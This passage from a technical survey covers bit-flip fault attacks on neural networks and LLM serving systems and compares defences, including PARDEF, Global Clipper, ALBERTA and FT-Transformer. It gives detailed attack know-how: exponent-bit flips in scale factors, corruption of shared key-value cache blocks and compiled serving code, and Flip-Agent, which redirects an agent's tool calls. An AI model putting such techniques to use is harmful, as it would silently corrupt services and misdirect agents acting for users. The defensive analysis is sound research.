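Forget and Rewire also makes important weights less critical, but does so by dropping weights that hardly affect the output and using their places to carry part of the important weights' contribution. According to *BitFlipScope*, this halves the gradient of an important weight. An attacker who ranks weights by gradient is then less likely to pick it and needs more flips.

Nazari and colleagues report that this cuts attack success by a factor of 1.4 to 4.2 on transformers, with less than 2% loss of accuracy. An attack that originally succeeded 84% of the time would still succeed 60% of the time at the low end of that range, which is a modest gain, and 20% of the time at the high end.

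Much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the new connections. In Liu and Chen's test, an attacker who knew them could recreate a known failure with one to six flips. Liu and Chen rewired only a small share of the connections to limit overhead, so rewiring more might protect better. Their timings may also make the method look slower than it needs to be, since it was originally tested on smaller transformers and lacks optimised software for LLMs. Still, changing which weights matter protects less against an informed attacker than reducing the error that a flip can cause.

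### PARDEF, from ResNets to DeiT

PARDEF, the defence by Duan and colleagues, addresses a somewhat different threat, in which someone alters a model file before the program loads it. It combines three measures:

- A secret key determines how the defender reorders and rescales the channels, so an attacker can't easily tell which stored channel is which.
- An error-correcting code adds one redundant bit for every seven bits of data, and the program repairs what it can while loading the file.
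- At run time, the program adds slight random noise to the weights and averages five passes. If the result is uncertain, it runs 25 passes and takes a vote.

On ResNet32 with CIFAR-10, ProFlip caused errors on 22.1% of images that the defended network had classified correctly before the attack. Removing the code from the defence raised this to 68.9%, more than removing either of the other parts. Any wrong answer counts as an error here, so these rates measure general damage rather than the success of a hidden backdoor.

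Duan and colleagues also designed attacks that exploit knowledge of the defence. Across two CNNs and three datasets, a 50-flip attack aimed at all three parts of the defence at once caused errors on 42 to 50% of images, compared with 71 to 85% for undefended networks under a simpler attack. PARDEF gives useful protection, but an informed attacker still succeeds often. *Aegis* did better than PARDEF against ordinary bit-flip attacks, but worse when an attacker changed many weights slightly or altered whole channels.

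These success rates are hard to reconcile with how the code is supposed to work. The program is meant to refuse to load a model when it detects damage it can't repair. About 30 to 36% of damaged blocks had such damage, so most 50-flip attacks should trigger a refusal. A model that isn't loaded can't misclassify images, so the experiments seem to have used damaged models that the rule would have rejected. Even with the rule enforced, an attacker could still take the service down by triggering refusals.

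A securely stored cryptographic hash of the weight file would detect tampering more simply than PARDEF, but it couldn't repair the damage. Neither would help if the attacker flips bits after the weights are loaded. With 75 such flips, PARDEF's error rate on ResNet32 rose from 45% to 70%. Rotated Robustness protects the weights while the model is running.

Duan and colleagues also tested PARDEF on two transformers, DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small, using ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They kept the CNN settings except for the uncertainty threshold, which they adjusted for each model. With 100 flips, the attack caused errors on 90 to 97% of images without the defence and on 36 to 44% with it. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. These results support the case for architecture-neutral defences, but they didn't repeat the adaptive attacks or compare PARDEF with other defences on DeiT.

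The code and the vote carried over unchanged, but the channel reordering needed new rules. Query and key channels must follow the same order within each attention head, or the dot product changes. The defender also can't rescale channels across layer normalisation without altering its statistics. Where only reordering is possible, the defender can hide an outlier channel but not shrink it, so a random flip in that channel does as much damage as before.

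Duan and colleagues haven't tested PARDEF on LLMs. Running at least five noisy copies of a model for every token could take a lot of compute, and each copy might need its own key-value cache. The defence doesn't assume a particular kind of layer, but the extra compute and memory may prevent its use on the largest transformers.

### Outliers in CNNs and RNNs

A few flips can also disable a CNN. *BitFlipScope* cites an attack in which MobileNet-V2, a small CNN, lost more than 75% of its accuracy after two flips. In the original experiments by Rakin and colleagues, 8-bit ResNets on CIFAR-10 fell almost to chance after 6 to 31 flips. Liu and Chen used the same search method on LLMs, which exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. These numbers can't be used to rank the architectures because the measures of failure differ, but they give no sign that severe damage from a few flips is specific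 to transformers.

Large activations may be part of the reason bit flips do damage in CNNs too. Fahradyan and colleagues found massive activations in a ResNet. Each weight in a CNN multiplies activations from one channel at many positions in the image, so a large channel would magnify an error wherever its values are high. Rakin and colleagues chose bits by their effect on the loss and didn't report whether those bits were linked to unusually large activations.

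An LSTM limits the mechanism in its hidden state, but not in its input vectors. Each entry of the hidden state is the product of a gate between 0 and 1 and a tanh between −1 and 1, so it can't exceed 1 in size. With the same illustrative scale of 0.01, a sign-bit flip in a weight that multiplies this state causes an immediate error of at most 1.28, compared with 7.68 for the outlier in OPT-125M. But the network reuses the damaged weight at every step, and the error can build up over a long sequence.

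Rotation doesn't require attention layers. In a convolution, the program could apply Q across the channels at every position and build Qᵀ into the filters without changing the output. In an LSTM, it could rotate the hidden state just before each multiplication. Researchers could find the largest channels in a trained ResNet, an LSTM and a transformer, and flip the sign bits of weights attached to those channels and to ordinary ones. They could then repeat the test after rotation, with the same weight format and a comparable measure of failure. If rotation removed the worst failures in all three, defenders could use a single method, originally designed for LLMs, for all three architectures.

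## Faults in activations, caches and other parts of a running model

Rotated Robustness and most other bit-flip defences protect a model's stored weights. A flipped bit can also change an activation, a quantisation scale, an entry in the key-value cache or the program that runs the model. Most research on activations and caches deals with soft errors, which are accidental, and its results apply only partly to deliberate attacks.

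### Accidents and attacks

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* reports that flipping one bit in a running GPU instruction made six small language models crash or give a wrong output without warning in roughly 15 to 30% of runs, depending on the model. Flipping eight bits did so in more than 75% of runs. Over 90% of the crashes came from illegal memory accesses. These crashes don't show up in experiments that flip bits only in weights or activations.

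The average failure rate matters most for accidents, but defending against attacks depends more on the worst fault an attacker can cause, which random tests are unlikely to find. In *ALBERTA*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023) flipped random bits in the activations of DeiT-base, a mid-sized ViT. In 22 of its 50 layers, none of 102,400 flips changed the predicted class. But a wide layer in this network produces about 600,000 activations per image, which at 32 bits each allows some 19 million single-bit faults. Even with no failures in 102,400 trials, more than 500 of those faults could still change the predicted class. To exploit one, an attacker would have to flip the bit before the program overwrites the activation, which is harder than flipping a bit in a stored weight.

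Error-correcting memory has the same limitation. The usual kind stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, and can repair one flipped bit in each 72-bit line but only detect two. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, tested it on two small ViTs with about 182 million bits of parameters each. Accuracy stayed high until about one bit in 100,000 had flipped. At that rate, the whole model has on average fewer than one line with two flips, but at ten times the rate it has about 73. An attacker who can place two flips in the same line can defeat the correction even when the overall error rate is low.

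Some defences work against both threats. *SANAI* (2026) embeds an error-correcting code with keyed parity bits in the weights. The tested language models collapsed at every error rate above zero without the code, but their perplexity stayed close to normal with it, even with up to 6% of bits flipped. The code also cut the success rate of a targeted attack to near zero in almost every case, because the flips landed in weights that it protected. The language-model tests used only 40% coverage, so an attack on unprotected weights would be a harder test.

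### Why clipping works less well in transformers

Range restriction is a low-overhead defence for CNNs. The defender runs sample images through the network, records the smallest and largest output of each activation function, and enforces those bounds at run time. A method called Ranger moves an out-of-range value to the nearest bound, while Clipper sets it to zero. If the normal range is 0 to 10 and a fault turns 3 into 3 × 10³⁸, Ranger passes on 10 and Clipper passes on 0. Either way, the remaining error is small and often has little effect on the network's final output.

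In a transformer, the bounds have to allow for activation outliers. In the OPT-125M layer with an outlier of about 6, a single bound would have to be at least 6, so it would let through an error of 5 in an ordinary channel. A separate bound for each channel would catch that error, but the defender would have to measure and store many more bounds.

Many transformer layers also have no activation function where a check would normally go. For example, the linear layers that produce queries, keys and values pass their results straight to attention. Clipping the output of softmax doesn't help, because that output always lies between 0 and 1. If a fault raises one attention score to 50, softmax gives that token a weight of nearly 1, which is within the normal range.

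In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) therefore added range checks to the linear layers inside attention blocks. They tested two transformer object detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, and two CNN detectors, YOLOv3 and SSD, in about 3.3 million inferences. The faults were bit flips in the sign or exponent of 32-bit numbers. The table shows the percentage of images on which a single flip changed DINO-DETR's detections or produced an invalid number.

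| Fault in | Dataset | No protection | Ranger | Clipper | Global Clipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | KITTI | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Activations | BDD100K | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Weights | KITTI | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Weights | BDD100K | 8.6 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 2.8 |

The older methods barely helped. Global Clipper reduced faulty inferences to 0% for activation faults on KITTI but not for weight faults, a distinction missing from the paper's abstract. Not every layer needs a check. In one test with a fault early in the attention block, checking only the last two linear layers cut faulty detections from 12% to 1%, the same as checking all four.

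Setting out-of-range values to zero can also do harm. On Lite-DETR, range checks that did this in all these layers cut average precision to between 54 and 68, depending on the test, while the faults alone left it between 71 and 82. Syed and colleagues brought precision back to about its normal level with a hybrid that sets out-of-range values to zero after activation functions but only caps them in linear layers. Lite-DETR probably needs some of the large values that the first version set to zero.

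Syed and colleagues also conclude that transformers resist soft errors better than CNNs. They tested two models of each kind, comparing faults in the transformers' attention blocks with faults in the CNNs' convolutions. Both transformers use deformable attention, which computes attention weights with a linear layer, so the tests don't cover the query-key products of standard attention.

A model's training and size also affect how often faults change its output. In the *ALBERTA* experiments, faults spread to the output more often in the original ViT than in DeiT-base, which differs mainly in its training. A random fault changed the predicted class 0.98% of the time in DeiT-base and 2.49% of the time in the much smaller DeiT-tiny. But DeiT-base performs 13.9 times as many operations per image, so if every operation is equally likely to fail, it makes about 5.5 times as many silent errors per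 image as DeiT-tiny.

### Checking a matrix multiplication

Checksums can catch errors that stay within the normal range. For example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

A semicolon separates the rows. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by B gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of AB. Those sums are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72, so the result passes the check.

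If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, so one of its entries is 8 too high. To find the row, the program can repeat the check with the second row counted twice. The second column should then add up to 122, but the damaged result gives 22 + 2·58 = 138, which is 16 too high. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in the second row, and subtracting 8 from that entry repairs it.

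Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, while each checksum takes about n², so the checksums add proportionally less computation as the matrices grow. The method does not depend on attention. Programs often run convolutions as matrix multiplications too, and each step of an LSTM consists largely of them.

ALBERTA uses a simpler version that compares one predicted total with the sum of the layer's outputs. In the example, the column sums of A are (4, 6) and the row sums of B are (11, 15), so the predicted total is 4·11 + 6·15 = 134, which equals the sum of all four entries of AB. This check can detect an error but not locate it, so the program reruns the layer. Because of floating-point rounding, the two totals rarely match exactly, so Liu and colleagues measured the normal mismatch in each layer and set the alarm threshold just above it.

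ALBERTA missed 31 (0.8%) of 3,890 faults that changed DeiT-base's answer, and added less than 0.2% to the computation. Duplicating the most vulnerable layers caught only 90% of such faults and took about 40% more computation. However, ALBERTA protects only linear layers, not the two matrix products inside attention (QKᵀ and the product of the attention weights with V). It also assumes that range restriction has already removed the largest errors.

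*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers both matrix products in attention and the softmax between them. Because e^(a+b) equals e^a·e^b, the exponential of a checksum that adds the scores should equal the product of the scores' exponentials. For example, scores of 2 and 1 add up to 3, and their exponentials, 7.39 and 2.72, multiply to 20.1, which is e³. The program can therefore check the query-key product and the exponentials together.

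Softmax also subtracts the largest score in each row, to avoid overflow, and divides by the sum of the exponentials. An error in the largest score cancels out in the division, unless it is so big that the exponentials overflow or all round to zero. The program checks only that the sum lies in a plausible range, with the number of tokens as the upper limit. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a fault that turned a sum of 2 into 900 would therefore pass the check, and the attention output would shrink by a factor of 450. Dai and colleagues accept such errors because they don't change the ranking of the tokens, but the size of the output also matters.

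At a rate of one error per 10 million bits, their checksums caught 92.5% of errors in the matrix products, compared with 48% for a traditional checksum. The softmax check caught about 97.2% of faults, with false alarms in 5.9% of cases. Protection increased attention time by an average of 13.9%. In simulations of four complete models, including GPT-2, detection added 4.7%, and correcting one flip in every attention calculation added 9.1%. These coverage figures aren't comparable with ALBERTA's because ALBERTA counts only faults that changed the final answer.

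The two methods also differ in which memory faults they can detect. The defender can compute ALBERTA's weight checksums before deployment, so a weight that flips later should cause a mismatch. Running the layer again would only repeat the error, however. FT-Transformer computes its checksums from the keys and values as it loads them. If a stored key is already wrong, the product and the checksum both use it, so they agree and the fault goes undetected.

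### Scale factors, normalisation and embeddings

A defence that protects only the main weight matrices leaves several other parts exposed. For each part, the table shows how far a single fault can spread and how long it can last.

| Part | What one fault can affect | How long it lasts | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation scale | Every weight that shares it | Until someone reloads the model | Spare copies, error-correcting memory |
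| Normalisation parameter | One coordinate of every token in that layer | Until someone reloads the model | Spare copies, error-correcting memory |
| Text embedding | Every use of one token | Until someone reloads the model | Error-correcting memory, checksums |
| Key-value cache | Later tokens in one text, or every request that shares the entry | Until the server discards the entry | Checksums on stored blocks |
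| Compiled serving code | Potentially every request | Until the system reloads the code | Code-integrity checks, latency monitoring |

The 8-bit format limits how much a bit flip can change a weight, but not how much it can change a scale factor. If the scale is a 16-bit floating-point number, flipping its top exponent bit can turn 0.01 into about 655, which multiplies every weight in its channel by 65,536. Liu and Chen cite a 2025 attack on ViTs that targets scale factors. With one 16-bit scale for every 4,096 weights, storing two spare copies of each scale would add only about 0.1% to the model's size.

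Some other compression methods create more values of this kind by generating blocks of weights from a short random seed, so one wrong bit in the seed can change a whole block. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing such faults by the number of reconstructed weights that change and the relative size of the error. These measures are more informative than a count of flipped bits, but the paper tests chosen faults in software and does not search for the most damaging attack.

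CNNs also have normalisation parameters. MSET, a method from Ahmadilivani and colleagues, protects these together with a ViT's other parameters. It copies the top exponent bit of each floating-point number into the two lowest bits, which hardly affect the value, and takes a majority vote of the three bits before the model runs. MSET needs no extra memory and kept accuracy high at about three times the error rate that error-correcting memory could handle. An attacker could defeat the vote by flipping two of the three bits, and the method doesn't apply to integer weights, which have no exponent.

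The type of normalisation may also affect how well a model absorbs faults in its activations, but the evidence is weak. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* found GPT-2 slightly more resilient than the much larger Qwen3-1.7B. It attributes this to GPT-2's use of layer normalisation, whereas Qwen3 uses RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean. But if a fault makes one of 2,048 entries enormous, both methods reduce it to almost the same value, about 45.24 with layer normalisation and 45.25 with RMSNorm. The two models also differ in many other ways, so a fair test would change only the normalisation and retrain.

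A fault in a text embedding affects fewer inputs, because it changes the vector of one token and has no direct effect on texts without that token. Some language models also use the embedding table to score the next token, so in those models the fault can raise or lower that token's score at every step. In a ViT, a fault in the patch embedding affects every patch of every image. Ahmadilivani and colleagues injected faults across all the parameters but didn't report embeddings separately, so their results don't show how sensitive embeddings are.

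### The key-value cache and the recurrent state

Faults in the key-value cache usually do less damage than faults in weights. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the caches of several LLMs, and accuracy on a question-answering test fell by only 0.23 to 0.78 points. Keys and values were about equally sensitive.

The position of the flipped bit matters more. In a 16-bit cache, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies or divides a value by 65,536, compared with 256 for the second bit and 16 for the third. Consistent with this, in fault simulations on Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B, the top two exponent bits were the critical ones.

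Hardware designers use this difference to save energy. Some memory chips lose their charge unless the hardware refreshes them, and fewer refreshes mean more bit errors. *Kelle* (2025) found that LLaMA2-7B tolerates some cache errors before its perplexity climbs, and proposes more frequent refreshes for important tokens and high-order bits. *SHIELD* (2026) compares the cache with short-lived activations. When errors could affect any bit of the activations, perplexity rose quickly once the error rate passed one in a million, but the model stayed stable with up to 25% of the low-order bits wrong if errors were limited to those bits. The low-order bits in the cache tolerated fewer errors because cached values last longer and the errors accumulate.

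A cache fault is more serious when requests share the cache. Many servers store the keys and values of a common system prompt once and reuse them for every request that starts with it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes the errors caused by a bit flip in a shared block as silent, selective and persistent. They affect only requests that use the damaged block, and they continue as long as it stays in memory.

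In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how often such a change does harm by flipping one bit in a shared block while a server ran Qwen3-8B. When they flipped the sign bit, 60% of the changed responses on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, went from correct to wrong, compared with 1.9% on a programming test. One likely reason is that many different programs can solve the same problem, while a factual question usually has one short answer. The harmed responses looked like ordinary mistakes, so they recommend checking the cached blocks instead of monitoring the output. The small average losses that Huang and colleagues found are therefore reassuring for single requests but not for shared prompts.

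An error in a transformer's cached value stays the same size for as long as the entry remains in the cache, whereas each update of an RNN's hidden state may shrink or enlarge an error. If a fault adds 8 to a cached value and later tokens give that position an attention weight of 0.01, the attention output for each of those tokens is off by 0.08. The model then caches slightly wrong keys and values for those tokens in deeper layers. A fault in a key can be worse, because it changes the attention weight itself.

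A transformer's cache is easier to check than an RNN's recurrent state. Cached keys and values don't change once the server has written them, so a checksum computed then remains valid. If a block fails the check, the server can discard it and recompute it from the text. An RNN overwrites its state at every step, so it would need a new checksum each time, and after an error the program would have to restore the last good copy of the state and reprocess the text from that point. If a server reused one saved recurrent state for many requests, a fault in that state would also affect all of them.

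### Compiled serving code

Faults can also corrupt the program that runs the model, even when every weight and cached value is correct. Many LLM servers compile parts of the model's computation while running. A program on the CPU then chooses which compiled version to use and sends the work to the GPU. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that flipping one bit in this program can make an LLM produce gibberish, or make it far slower without changing its answer.

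In tests with real memory faults on four models, requests that normally took about one second took 76 to 107 seconds and returned exactly the same text, so an accuracy test would miss the slowdown. Neither LM-Fix nor Forget and Rewire, which both defend weights, made a useful difference, because the weights were intact.

Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring response times, watching for unexpected recompilation, and protecting the code itself, for example by checking its integrity or duplicating important decisions. A check that runs in the same unprotected program could itself be a target. The physical tests used one machine without error-correcting memory, so they don't show how easily the attack would work on a typical data-centre server. Any network that runs through similar compiled code could have the same weakness, whether or not it uses attention.

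### Longer answers and misdirected tools

Faults in weights can also cause harm that accuracy doesn't measure. *JITterFlip* cites attacks that make a model generate text for longer before it stops. Each extra token takes computing time and adds to the cache, so one damaged model can slow a service for other users even if the useful part of each answer is correct. Fault tests for LLMs should therefore record output length and response time as well as accuracy.

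Agents create another problem because they act before they give a final answer. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that its attack, Flip-Agent, can change which outside service an agent uses without changing its final recommendation. In the paper's shopping example, the agent sends the purchase through a different platform. A list of approved tools wouldn't catch this if both platforms were on it. Comparing the agent's tool calls with those of an undamaged copy could reveal the change, but only if the test inputs included the attacker's trigger.
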